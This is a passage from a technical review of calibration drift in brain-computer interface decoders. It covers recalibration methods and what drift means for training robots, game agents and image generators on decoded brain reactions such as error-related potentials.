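An implant avoids a major cause of drift in EEG because nobody has to reposition the electrodes each morning. But surgery and the brain's response to it also change the signal. The signal's growth in the first six months may reflect changes where the electrodes met the tissue. Calibration during that period would be a poor basis for a decoder that had to last for years.

Electrodes can also stop working or lose contact with the cells they record. Some of the hair-thin electrode threads in the first person to receive a Neuralink implant stopped sending data after his operation, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. Rescaling can't recover the lost signals, so engineers have to refit the decoder to rely on the remaining electrodes.

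Electrodes inside the cortex can record individual neurons, which makes them precise but sensitive to small changes in recording conditions. Their decoders have typically needed recalibration within hours, while decoders for surface electrodes may last for days or longer. A surface electrode sums the activity of many neurons, so losing the signal from a few matters less.

ALS itself is a further cause of drift. The brain shrinks as neurons die, which can increase the distance between the cortex and electrodes on its surface. Ouyang and colleagues could not separate this effect from changes in electrical resistance, because their equipment reported exact values only for electrodes with high resistance. The man's tongue also grew weaker, and the decoder sometimes confused "too" with "gee". If the disease makes the brain activity for two syllables more alike, even perfect recalibration may not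 separate them again.

### Pretraining on 50,000 hours of recordings

Neuralink's users control a computer through electrodes in the motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement. Łysoń (2026) reports in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that they used to spend about 55 minutes a week on calibration, usually around 10 minutes a day. In October 2026 the company described a way to reduce this time using more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings collected over more than two years. Much of this data had no labels showing what the person was trying to do.

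The company used it to pretrain an encoder, a network that detects recurring patterns and turns noisy, changing activity into a steadier representation. The encoder learned from each participant's own recordings (Antipov, 2026, *Рекорд мозга*). A decoder then needs only a short labelled calibration to map this representation to intended cursor movements.

Some participants could then calibrate for about 10 minutes a week instead of 10 minutes a day. Some decoders worked well for more than three weeks, while earlier ones had lasted only days. In one experiment, a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier was still usable, but that is a single case, and the three-week results are a better guide to what users might expect.

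Neuralink has much more data than academic groups usually do, although *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025), an academic project, pretrained its network on 2,000 hours of recordings. Even so, Łysoń notes that models combining several people's recordings have not yet improved live use. For now, the gains come from learning one person's brain signals well. Neuralink hopes to pool participants' data and reduce calibration to a single step or none, according to Jin (2026) in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*.

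Annotators could provide many hours of unlabelled EEG by wearing a headset while they work. An encoder trained on these recordings might learn to ignore shifts in baseline or electrode contact. But the annotators would still have to provide some labels, because unlabelled recordings can't reveal a change in how EEG signals map to labels.

### Good and bad days with an EEG speller

Most annotators would wear scalp electrodes, which have given less encouraging results at home. Nine people with ALS used a P300 speller independently for two to ten months, in a programme involving Helen Hayes Hospital in New York State. A trained relative or carer fitted each user with an eight-electrode cap. The users regularly copied 10 to 20 prescribed characters, which gave the researchers ground-truth labels. A run counted as successful if at least 70% of the characters were right.

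By that standard, 353 of 552 runs (64%) succeeded. The most consistent user succeeded in 87% of runs, while two users each succeeded in just under half. Five of the nine users had at least one run with every character right and at least one with every character wrong.

Accuracy stayed fairly flat over time, with some users improving slightly and others getting slightly worse, but it could vary widely within a single day. If accuracy mostly fluctuates, refitting the decoder after every bad run could fit it to a temporary state and make it worse once the person recovers. However, the staff checked the decoder against new data about once a week, so the flat trend does not show how a decoder would perform unattended.

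Electrical resistance was not significantly higher in the bad runs for any user, so poor electrode contact did not explain them. Bad runs had more very slow activity, at 1 to 3 cycles a second, and less alpha activity. This could reflect drowsiness or poor attention, but the researchers did not measure either directly. In Maswanganyi and colleagues' experiment with flickering balls, stronger alpha activity instead accompanied worse detection. A system that used alpha strength to decide when an annotator was too tired to continue would therefore need testing on the annotator's specific task.

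### Intended words and involuntary reactions

All these home users could see the decoder's output. If a cursor veers left, its user can aim further right, and if a sentence comes out wrong, the speaker can correct it or try again. Their results therefore partly reflect how well they worked around the decoder's mistakes. In AI training, a decoded reaction might go straight into the reward. Even if an annotator noticed that the decoder had misread a reaction, they could not reproduce it at will, and seeing the same answer again would probably produce a weaker one. When nobody confirms the output, engineers can sometimes infer the intended target from the task. Researchers have tested this approach on implant recordings spanning five years, but a person's opinion of a new answer has no on-screen target to infer.

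Language also helps correct errors. If a speech decoder can't tell whether a sound was "b" or "p", the rest of the sentence often settles it. Ouyang and colleagues used no language model, and their better decoder got about a third of the syllables wrong. A judgement that an answer is bad comes with no surrounding sentence that could correct it. A language model can also hide early drift, because the words may stay right while the estimates of individual sounds get worse.

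The long speech studies had one participant each, and Neuralink had implanted its device in only 12 people by September 2025. The implants decoded attempted speech or movement, and the EEG speller decoded which character a person was attending to. None of these systems decoded whether the person approved of what they saw. For people whose speech is changing, Ouyang and colleagues suggest choosing words or commands that produce clearly different brain activity, but engineers who want to train an AI system on approval and disapproval have to distinguish those two states, however similar the brain activity is.

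## Tests of methods that recalibrate a decoder

The man with the speech implant kept his decoder accurate partly by confirming sentences, which gave it a steady supply of ground-truth labels. Most applications have fewer labels or none. Engineers have developed several ways to recalibrate without labels, each of which relies instead on an assumption about the person's signals or behaviour.

### Five families of methods

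Supervised refitting is the simplest method. The person repeats a short series of tasks with known answers, and engineers fit the decoder again. This can correct an offset shift, a gain change or a mapping change, as long as the labels are right and the calibration task resembles the real one. Its main drawback is the time it takes, because the person can't use the device for anything else during calibration.

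Baseline correction rescales the signal by its recent average and often its recent spread, as the speech implant did. It needs no labels, but it assumes that the person's intentions or judgements occur in the same proportions as before. For example, the error detector reads 2 for correct moves and 8 for errors, with a cut-off of 5. If engineers fit it while a robot errs in 20% of its moves, the average reading is 3.2. A worse robot that errs in 80% of its moves raises the average to 6.8. The correction treats this rise as drift, even though the person's responses haven't changed, and subtracts 3.6 from every reading. Errors now read 4.4, so the decoder misses them all. Comparing each response with the signal just before the event, as Ouyang and colleagues did with syllables, avoids this mistake.

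Distribution matching looks for a transformation that makes the new signals, taken together, resemble the old ones, so that the old decoder can keep working. A common version for EEG is Euclidean alignment, which transforms each trial X as follows:

aligned trial = R^(−1/2) X

Here R is the average covariance matrix of the person's trials in that session. It describes how strongly each channel varies and which channels rise and fall together. After alignment, every session has the same average covariance, which removes many differences in gain and in how the electrodes mix brain sources. Alignment relies on the same assumption as covariate shift, that a given pattern still goes with the same intention or judgement once the signals match.

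Self-training refits a decoder using its own outputs as labels, which can make drift permanent if nothing else corrects them. For example, after the gain change that lowered the reading for errors from 8 to 4, the decoder would label errors as correct moves, and refitting on those labels would make it less accurate. Self-training therefore needs outside information to correct the labels, such as the positions of the buttons on a screen.

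Pretraining fits a large network to recordings from many people or many days before anyone adapts it to a new user or session. Neuralink, for example, pretrained its encoder on each participant's own past recordings. The assumption is that the earlier recordings already contain the kinds of variation that will appear in later ones.

Many systems combine these approaches. Cecotti and colleagues sorted EEG papers on nonstationarity by their main method. About 40% of the papers kept adapting the decoder during use, and about 30% relied on the geometry of covariance matrices.

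### Five years of drift in one man's motor cortex

*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of these methods. It covers 73 sessions, recorded between 2016 and 2021, in which a man with a spinal cord injury moved a cursor to targets on a screen. Two 96-electrode implants recorded activity from the hand area of his motor cortex, and a linear decoder converted it into cursor velocity.

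Many electrodes in this area pick up more activity when the person intends to move in one particular direction. Their average activity can drift (an offset shift), and their preferred direction can change (a mapping change). Decoder accuracy is given here as R², where 1 means perfect prediction and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average. In one example, an old decoder had an R² of −0.21 on new data, and correcting the baseline raised it to 0.23. In another, baseline correction left R² at about −0.02, while a newly fitted decoder reached 0.53.

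To measure the offset shift, the team modelled the decoder's output as

decoded velocity = c × (true direction) + b + noise

and divided the size of the constant error b by c, the strength of the signal when the man was pushing hardest. They first removed any bias already present in the true directions. The resulting index averaged 0.12 on the blocks used to fit a decoder and 0.24 on other blocks from the same session. After one to two weeks, its median was about 0.79. With a constant error that large to the right, a full effort to move left would produce only 21% of the normal speed.

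The team fitted a separate decoder to each session and measured changes in direction as the angle between the decoders' weights. The median angle was 41 degrees for two decoders from the same session and 71 degrees for decoders from sessions one to two weeks apart. Some of the 41 degrees is probably error from fitting each decoder to limited data, so only part of the 71 degrees is drift between days. Over the same interval, the median R² fell from 0.39 to 0.21. Baseline correction can remove the bias but can't correct the change in direction.

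### Inferring where the user wanted to go

Wilson and colleagues' own method, PRI-T, is a form of self-training that relies on how people use a cursor. It divides the screen into a 20-by-20 grid and treats the user's target as a hidden state, inferred from the cursor's movements. The model assumes that the target has a 99.9% chance of staying the same from one 20-millisecond step to the next, and that the cursor usually heads towards the target but varies more in direction when close to it. PRI-T uses these assumptions to calculate the most likely sequence of targets, then refits the decoder to predict the direction from the cursor to the inferred target. In the main experiments, the refitting gave more weight to moments when the inferred target was more certain.

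An older method, retrospective target inference (RTI), uses only selections. When the user selects a button, RTI assumes they had been moving towards it for the previous few seconds.

The team compared these methods with two that match distributions, factor analysis stabilization and ADAN. Factor analysis stabilization finds a few patterns of activity shared across electrodes that carry most of the movement signal. It then rotates the new day's patterns to line up with the old ones, using the electrodes that changed least as a guide. ADAN does something similar with a neural network.

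The first comparison used stored recordings from 239 pairs of sessions in which baseline correction still worked reasonably well. For each pair, the team updated the earlier session's decoder with each method and tested it on the later session. On a scale where supervised refitting scores 1, baseline correction alone had a median score of 0.78, while PRI-T and the two matching methods scored between 0.89 and 0.91. Averaging the outputs of PRI-T and factor analysis raised the score to 0.96. But all these methods failed when the signals had rotated by about 90 degrees or more, and none could update a decoder across a gap of many months in one step.

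### Two simulated months

Many small steps might work even if one large step fails. Testing this on a person would have taken daily sessions for months, so the team simulated a user whose signals drifted at a rate estimated from the man's recordings. Each day's pattern kept 91% of its alignment with the previous day's. At that rate, the angle between the current pattern and the first day's reaches about 59 degrees after one week and 75 degrees after two. The simulated user saw the cursor with a short delay and kept pushing it towards the target.

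The table gives each method's average time to reach a target after 60 days, over 200 runs. Trials lasted at most 10 seconds.

| Method | Updated in one step from the first day | Updated every day |
|---|---|---|
| Old decoder, only cursor speed adjusted | 9.57 s | – |
| Factor analysis stabilization | 8.58 s | about twice the supervised time |
| RTI | 8.37 s | 1.78 s |
| PRI-T | 7.91 s | 1.50 s |
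| Supervised refitting | – | 1.54 s |

With daily updates, both forms of target inference did about as well as supervised refitting. In a 30-day version of the test, PRI-T gave control similar to supervised refitting with only 80 seconds of use a day. It also worked better with weak signals than RTI, which gets no labels when the user can no longer select anything. Daily distribution matching worked much better than matching in a single step, but in some runs the cursor became uncontrollable.

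Chained matching gets less accurate over time because each day's estimate of the rotation builds on the previous day's. If each estimate is off by 10 degrees in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, but their typical total still grows with the square root of the number of days, to about 77 degrees after 60 days. Matching today's signals to yesterday's doesn't detect errors already present in yesterday's alignment. The problem is worse for cursor control because people move in all directions about equally often, so their signals form a roughly circular cloud that looks much the same after a rotation.

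Target inference does not inherit the error in this way, because the user corrects for it. If the decoder is off by 30 degrees, the cursor veers away from the button, and the user sees this and steers it back until it arrives. The cursor's path therefore reveals the target despite the faulty decoder, and the new decoder learns from that target, so the error shrinks. Wilson and colleagues tested this by letting chained matching run until the decoder was at least 70 degrees off, then switching methods for five days. More matching at best kept the error from growing, while both forms of target inference reduced it far below its starting level.

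The stored recordings support the same explanation. PRI-T had no advantage over matching on them, and nobody had steered with the outdated decoder whose outputs PRI-T was using. But corrections alone aren't enough, since PRI-T also failed in the simulation when it had to recalibrate across a 60-day gap in one step. The decoder must still work well enough for the user to reach some targets.

### A month with a real user

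The man then alternated between three decoders over 28 days. One was fixed apart from baseline correction, another used factor analysis stabilization, and the third used PRI-T. PRI-T gave the fastest control overall, and its advantage was largest when his brain activity differed most from the first day. In separate recordings from the second week, made before he had control of the cursor, PRI-T's output correlated 81% more strongly with the true direction than the matching method's output did.

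This test doesn't show errors accumulating in a real person, because the method always matched new signals to those from the first day. The evidence for accumulation therefore comes from the simulation, where drift was steadier than in real signals. The man's signals moved partly back towards their original pattern, so his time per target with the fixed decoder fell from 6.83 seconds on day 14 to 3.61 seconds on day 28.

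The test also used a kind of label, though one that is easy to obtain. At the start of each day, the team told the man to relax for 30 seconds, so they knew his intention during that time. They then set the decoders' baselines so that the average cursor velocity during this rest was zero.

Because no experimenter sets targets in everyday use, the team also refitted decoders using recordings of a second man writing emails, browsing the web and reading e-books, then tested them on tasks with known targets. More personal-use data narrowed the gap between PRI-T and supervised refitting but did not close it.

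### What a passive observer does not provide

A cursor user gives target inference a label for almost every moment of movement. At one step per 20 milliseconds, 400 seconds of use contain 20,000 of them. These results suggest an argument about systems that decode reactions:

1. A mapping change can leave the overall distribution of signals unchanged, so unlabelled signals can't always reveal it.
2. Correcting such a change requires other evidence of what the person intended or judged.
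3. In cursor control without prompts, this evidence comes from users who see the decoder's mistakes and correct them.
4. A person whose reactions a system reads passively neither sees the decoder's output nor corrects it.

Passive decoding therefore lacks the labels that made long-term recalibration work for the cursor. This argument doesn't apply to an offset shift or a simple gain change, which can often be corrected without labels, nor does it rule out getting labels from another source.

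A system could show people the decoded score and let them correct it. After each answer from a chatbot, the screen might display "disliked", and the annotator would press a key if that was wrong. Card and colleagues' participant did something similar with his sentences. The method would supply real labels, although one per answer instead of 50 per second. However, a score left uncorrected could still be wrong. People correct a cursor that misses its button because the miss keeps them from getting what they want, but a wrong score has no consequence for the annotator, who may let it pass when tired. If the system treated every uncorrected score as confirmed, it would train on its own mistakes. Seeing a score might also sway people who had no firm opinion.

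Asking for an explicit judgement on a small, random sample of answers would avoid having to guess what silence means. This is probably the most workable version of the reply, but anyone who adopts it accepts the argument's conclusion, because the labels then come from ratings.

Another way to get labels is to use task outcomes. If a robot arm knocks over a bottle, the event is probably an error whatever the decoder reports. Anchor trials, in which errors are inserted deliberately, are a controlled version of this method. Outcomes are useful for robots, but they don't show what the observer thought, since an observer may miss a collision or dislike a clumsy success. A decoder refitted on outcomes would gradually learn to predict outcomes, which the training system already has. When only the person's opinion matters, as with the tone of a letter, there may be no outcome to use.

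A second decoder could also provide labels. *NEuroMOrphic Neural-Response Decoding System for Adaptive and Personalized Neuro-Prosthetics’ Control* describes a movement decoder that chooses between walking and standing idle, paired with a decoder of the user's satisfaction. Because there are only two options, dissatisfaction implies that the other was right. But the satisfaction decoder must learn partly from the movement decoder's predictions, because the intended movement is unknown in live use. If both drift, neither can serve as an independent check on the other.

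### Passive viewing with a known set of pictures

Some passive decoders recalibrate without labels or corrections, so premise 3 describes only one source of evidence. In experiments on these decoders, people look at pictures while wearing an EEG cap, and the decoder must identify which picture from a known set they saw. *GALA* (2026) reports that the strongest published decoders are right only 20% to 30% of the time for people outside the training data.

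The GALA method treats the person's EEG responses and the candidate pictures as two clouds of points and searches for the best way to align them. It repeats this as more unlabelled EEG arrives, and estimates how often each picture appears. Towards the end of the recordings, it was the most accurate label-free method in all 60 test settings, beating the next best by an average of 6.6 percentage points.

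*CHORUS* (2026) instead aligns a new person's EEG with the response expected from other people to each picture. Before calibration, a new person's responses to 200 pictures were more similar in structure to the average of other people's responses (0.72, where 1 means the same structure) than to a computer's numerical descriptions of the pictures (0.59).

Alignment works with hundreds of pictures because the responses to them form a cloud with a distinctive shape, so few alignments fit well. Approval and disapproval produce only two clusters, which fit about equally well either way round. Knowing that disapproval is rarer would settle which cluster is which, but engineers would then need to know roughly how often the AI system fails. Aligning an annotator's responses with other people's expected reactions to the same answers would provide more structure, but it would also treat sincere disagreement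 with the majority as drift and remove it.

### Mixed results for EEG alignment

Almagor, Avin and colleagues (2022), in *Using Autoencoders to Denoise Cross-Session Non-Stationarity*, trained a network to compress the first day's EEG into a few numbers and reconstruct it. In two datasets of imagined movement, decoders that used the reconstructed signal stayed accurate on later days without recalibration. The recording session could be identified from the part of the signal that the network discarded, but not from the reconstruction. Almagor and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction captures the person's intention in a form that doesn't change between sessions.

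*Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) reports that aligning each person's EEG to a common reference made it harder to tell whose recording it was and improved decoding for new people. But the relations between mental conditions, such as how far apart the signals for two imagined movements lie, still differed between people as much as before. Alignment can't change these relations under the distance measure used, because applying one invertible linear transformation to all of a person's trials leaves the distances unchanged. Training a network to make people's responses more similar didn't improve agreement on new data either. A signal can therefore lose its traces of a person or a day while its patterns still mean different things across people or days.

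The benefit of alignment also depends on the task. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), none of 18 tests of alignment produced a reliable gain for new people. The largest improvement was 3.9 percentage points, but the decoder's accuracy before alignment was slightly below chance. Aligning a decoder's inputs can't restore usable signal if the decoder found little to begin with.

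### Decoders pretrained on many people

Pretraining reduces the amount of calibration data needed for decoding from the motor cortex. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* describes NDT3, a network pretrained on data from more than 30 monkeys and humans, which improved decoding on eight tasks. *Neural Data Transformer 3*, a poster by Ye and colleagues about the same network, reports that it outperformed training from scratch with up to 90 minutes of new data.

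The NDT3 team nevertheless doubts that scale alone will solve the problem of varying sensors. It gives the example of an implant that records two noisy neurons, one active when the person moves left and the other when they move right. The network needs some data from this person's brain to find out which neuron is which, however many other brains it has learned from. The same problem recurs whenever drift causes an electrode to pick up a different neuron. *RPNT* (2026) criticises earlier pretrained networks for having no explicit mechanism to deal with such changes. *Brain-Conditioned Action Policies for Neural Motor Decoding* (2026) describes a newer design, SPINT, that infers each neuron's role from unlabelled activity.

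EEG networks face a harder problem because caps differ in the number and position of electrodes and the signal is weaker. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten pretrained networks on 54 datasets, mostly on people outside the training data. Seven ranked above EEGConformer, a network trained from scratch, when the team fine-tuned each whole network for the task. The number fell to five when the team kept the pretrained part fixed and fitted only a simple final layer. Pretraining therefore reduces the need for labelled data from the task but doesn't remove it.

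The gains varied widely between tasks. In one test, people looked at one of 40 targets that flickered at different frequencies. After fine-tuning, a pretrained network called LaBraM identified the right target 70% of the time for new people, compared with about 6% or less for two networks trained from scratch. For error-related potentials (ErrPs), where guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, the best fine-tuned pretrained network reached 52.7% and EEGConformer reached 54.2%.

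The ErrP result is weak evidence against decoding a new annotator's reactions without calibration. The recordings cover only six people, so each of the three runs tested about one person. The team also used the same general procedure for every dataset, without adapting it to ErrPs. Earlier generic ErrP decoders, built specifically for this response, did transfer to some new people.

Researchers also disagree about whether larger networks help. Lu and colleagues found that larger networks, and those pretrained on more datasets, tended to rank higher, while the number of hours and people in the data mattered less. In *EEG-FM-Compass*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 pretrained networks on 13 datasets. Larger networks were not consistently better, and specialised networks trained from scratch remained competitive on many tasks. The networks in these comparisons also differ in age and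 design. In Lu and colleagues' analysis, publication year predicted rank better than size did, so part of the apparent benefit of scale may come from better methods.

Pretraining on data from many caps and laboratories could help a network cope with drift, since such data include many kinds of offset shift and gain change. Lu and colleagues' ErrP test doesn't show whether it does, because it measures transfer to new people and not to the same person on a later day. A direct test would fit a pretrained network to an observer's ErrPs once, leave it unchanged for several weeks, and compare its hit rate and false-alarm rate with those of a small decoder fitted on the same day.

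## Experiments that trained agents on decoded reactions

Tests of recalibration measure how well a decoder recovers what a person intended. Some researchers also train a machine on the decoder's output, and calibration drift could then change the machine's behaviour.

Researchers were training agents on decoded brain reactions before large language models existed. Poole and Lee's survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) lists work going back to 2010, when Iturrate and colleagues used EEG as a reward signal for a robot. In 2015, Iturrate's group decoded error-related potentials (ErrPs) from people watching a device reach for targets, and used them to teach the device which movements were right. Akinola and colleagues used ErrPs in 2020 to speed up learning in robot navigation. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues used them to train game-playing agents in *Accelerating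 Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), which appeared as a journal article in 2021.

Many of the earlier systems needed a decoder fitted to each user, or kept adapting the decoder during use. Kim and colleagues regard this as an obstacle to wider use, and their 2025 experiment did neither.

### A robot arm and stored brain recordings

Kim and colleagues used three kinds of reward to train a simulated arm to carry a red can past obstacles. The sparse reward gave points for completing the task and penalties for collisions. The dense reward added hand-designed points for staying close to an ideal path. The EEG reward instead added 1 − p, where p is the decoded probability that an observer noticed an error.

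For each of the 12 participants, the team trained the decoder on data from the other 11 and then kept it fixed. The decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time for most participants. The arm trained for 150 attempts of 1,000 steps each, and the team repeated the training five times per participant. The table shows the share of attempts in which the arm delivered the can.

| Stage of training | Sparse reward | EEG reward | Dense reward |
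|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Middle third | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Final third | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The EEG reward produced a working arm, even for some participants with weak decoders, while the sparse reward produced none. But the spreads around the final success rates are very large, at 0.39 for EEG and 0.45 for the dense reward. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation can't exceed 0.50 when the average is 0.54, as it was for the dense reward. If the spreads are standard deviations, most arms trained with the dense reward must have nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, and few had a success rate close to the average.

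The evidence that the arm learned human preferences is weaker than the evidence that it learned the task. Path efficiency, the length of the ideal path divided by the length of the arm's path, ended at 0.59 with EEG, 0.60 with the sparse reward and 0.74 with the dense one. Kim and colleagues argue that people prefer a robot to keep its distance from obstacles, even if it takes a longer route. That may be true, but the 12 participants had watched a different, real robot, and no one asked them how this arm should move.

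Kim and colleagues also don't explain how they chose which stored recording to play after each movement of the simulated arm, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the software played a recording of an error response whenever the arm did something wrong, some rule must have defined "wrong", and the arm was learning from that rule, with the decoder's mistakes added. If the software played recordings regardless of what the arm did, the reward held no information about the arm's behaviour, and the improvement needs another explanation. A comparison with agents that received random numbers in place of the decoded reward would have helped to distinguish these cases.

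The same EEG responses were also almost certainly reused for many training steps, because recording a separate two-second window for each of the 150,000 steps would take 83 hours per participant.

Replay removes most of the ways a person's signals could drift, because fatigue, habituation and changing expectations can't alter a stored response. The experiment also did not compare results across days. It shows that an agent can learn from a decoder with a moderate error rate, as long as that rate stays constant. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports the same experiment and figures, so it is not a replication.

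### How much weight to give the brain signal

A system that combines a decoded reward with a task reward needs a weight for each. In their July 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for the brain signal, and 0.7 gave the fastest learning and the highest final score. In November 2025, Kim, Shin and Jang, in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, found nearly the opposite with the same 12 people's recordings. They used the formula

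total reward = task reward + α (0.5 − p)

so that an undecided decoder, with p at 0.5, adds nothing. A probable error lowers the reward and a probable success raises it.

| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

A moderate weight helped, but the highest one did harm. The spread of the success rates, between 0.32 and 0.45, is larger than any difference between the rates, so exactly which weight works best is uncertain. With a weight of 0.3, however, the arm learned faster than with the sparse reward for nearly all of the 12 participants' recordings.

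Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that a high weight amplifies the decoder's mistakes and makes the arm too cautious, since the arm with the lowest success rate also had the fewest collisions. An observer has little to object to when the arm barely moves. They also conclude that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but in their data average collisions rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and fell only slightly at 0.3.

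Several differences could explain why 0.7 worked in July and 0.5 failed in November. The two papers use different reward formulas, and the arm trained for 250,000 steps in the later one. I think the difference in the sparse reward probably matters most.

In July, the arm learned nothing without the brain signal, so the extra guidance had little to disrupt. In November, the arm had some success without the signal, and weighting the signal heavily could disrupt what it was already learning.

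A weight that suits one decoder and task may therefore be wrong for another, or for the same decoder once its accuracy falls. Kim and colleagues propose starting with a low weight and raising it as training progresses. With a live observer, that schedule would give the brain signal the most influence late in the session, when fatigue may have weakened it.

### Blood flow in place of electrical activity

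In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) at Tufts University used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood flow in the outer brain. In the study, 25 people wore a sensor headband while they watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander or the game Flappy Bird. Each task lasted two to five minutes. The software deliberately made the agents fail at times, which supplied the labels.

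The decoders did well only on people whose data they had been trained on. The team measured them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops if a decoder misses cases or flags too many. Guessing would have scored 0.50. Decoders trained and tested on one person averaged 0.79 when separating good from bad performance. Decoders trained on a group averaged 0.67 on new data from that group, but only about 0.49 on a new person. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the new person's data raised this to about 0.55. Participants also described watching the lander and Flappy Bird as "boring", which the team suspects weakened the signal, and supervising a competent AI system could easily be as dull.

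In 2026 the group used the robot recordings to train an agent. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, replayed data from 21 people to a simulated arm that was learning to pick up a cube, and compared three places to insert the decoded signal. It could change the reward, the priority with which the arm revisited a stored experience, or the Q-value, which is the learner's estimate of the total future reward after an action. For a decoder that sorts actions into classes, the adjustment was

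new value = β × (old value + c × typical value for the decoded class)

where c is the decoder's confidence and β sets the overall scale. Suppose the old Q-value is 2, good actions typically have a Q-value of 3, and the decoder is 70% confident that this action was good. With β at 1, the new value is 2 + 0.7 × 3, or 4.1.

Changing the Q-value helped most, changing the priority helped a little, and changing the reward, as Kim and colleagues did, made little or no difference. A plausible reason is that the arm's learning algorithm already compensated for sparse rewards by treating a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the cube ended up, so an extra reward added less. The brain signal also improved learning only early in training, until the arm succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts.

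This experiment had better controls than the EEG ones. The comparison agent received the same stored experiences without the brain signal, so the extra experience can't explain the gain. The team also corrupted the decoder's output at random, and the gain from changing the Q-value shrank towards zero as the corruption increased. The decoded signal therefore probably caused the gain. It is less clear how much of the signal came from people's judgements, because the labels measured how close each action was to what a nearly optimal program would have done. The decoder had also trained on data from the same participants, which is when these decoders work best.

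Of these training experiments, the corruption test comes closest to a drift test, but random mistakes are a mild form of drift because they affect good and bad actions alike. A decoder with an offset shift may label nearly every action bad, and one with a mapping change may consistently rate the wrong actions higher.

### Faces and skin

Cameras are a cheaper way to read reactions. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues describe an experiment by Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues in which a program classified a person's expression and gave an agent a positive reward for "happy" and a negative one for "sad". The EMPATHIC system could update an agent's behaviour from facial reactions in real time.

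Santaniello, Russell and colleagues object that some of these systems require people to adjust their expressions on purpose. A deliberate smile is probably easier to decode on a new day than a spontaneous one, since the person can make it larger if the system misses it. But a deliberate smile is an instruction, much like pressing a button, and the person has to keep making the effort. In the same paper, they suggest adding skin conductance and muscle activity to later systems, though skin conductance would bring the problem of habituation into training.

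### Image generators guided by EEG

Zhang and colleagues' image system comes closest to Donoso's proposal, although it steers image generators instead of training them. Each time the decoder classified an image as unsatisfactory, a language model compared the image with the request and rewrote the prompt, up to five times. Five people then said whether the final image satisfied them.

Satisfaction rose with all seven image generators. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it rose from 65% for the first image to 92% at the end, and with Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model, it rose from 3% to 28%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that EEG guided the images towards what people wanted, but they didn't test the same prompt rewriting without EEG. The improvement may have come from better prompts, from the decoder stopping the process at good images, or both.

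A rough calculation helps separate the effect of rewriting from that of the decoder's filtering. Suppose rewriting achieved nothing, and each new GPT-4o image had the same 65% chance of satisfying the person. A decoder that judged satisfaction correctly 81% of the time would still raise the final figure to about 88%, because it would reject more bad images than good ones. For Stable Diffusion XL, the same calculation gives only about 10%, well below the 28% the team observed, so rewriting probably accounted for much of the gain there. The calculation overstates the decoder's effect, because a hard prompt is likely to fail repeatedly.

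If drift made this system's decoder read satisfaction as dissatisfaction, people would see good images replaced and could switch the system off. If the decoder made the opposite mistake, they would receive the first image, as they would have without the headset. Neither mistake would change the image generator, whereas training on the misread reactions would build the mistakes into the model.

The recording conditions were also favourable, because participants rested for about three minutes between 12-minute blocks and rated their attention at 4.07 out of 5 on average. The decoders for all ten people performed clearly above chance, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance is still limited without calibration for each person.

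### Undoing unwanted commands

A decoded reaction can also correct a machine immediately, without training it. Weger and colleagues published such a system in *Nature Communications* in November 2026. *When a brain interface should undo a command*, from BCI, Decoded (2026), a newsletter on brain-computer interfaces, describes how it worked. Ten people with epilepsy, who had electrodes in their brains for medical monitoring, made grasping movements to steer a car in a simple racing game. The interface sometimes changed lanes when they didn't want it to. A separate decoder, fitted to each person, checked the first second of brain activity after a lane change for a response to an error.

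*Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, evidently an earlier version of the work, reports that this response began in the anterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, and spread to the prefrontal cortex. In an analysis of stored recordings, signals from the anterior insula separated wanted from unwanted lane changes with up to 93% accuracy.

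Two of the ten people played with live correction, which returned the car to its original lane whenever the decoder detected an error. The team set the decoder to avoid false alarms, and it caught about 75% of errors with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Both players' results improved, but by different amounts.

BCI, Decoded works out when such a correction is worthwhile. If e is the share of commands that are wrong, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then after automatic reversal

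remaining errors = e (1 − h) + (1 − e) f

The first term counts errors that the decoder misses, and the second counts correct commands that it wrongly reverses. With a hit rate h of 75% and a false-alarm rate f of 5%, correction lowers a command error rate of 10% to 7% but raises one of 1% to 5.2%. Correction helps only if the original error rate e exceeds f / (h + f), which is 6.25% here.

Drift could make the correction add errors. Suppose that after some weeks the hit rate has fallen to 50% and the false-alarm rate has risen to 10%. By the same formula, the break-even point is now about 17%, so correction raises the interface's error rate from 10% to 14%. That is four more errors in every 100 commands, whereas correction previously removed three. The player would at least see the car swerve back and could steer again.

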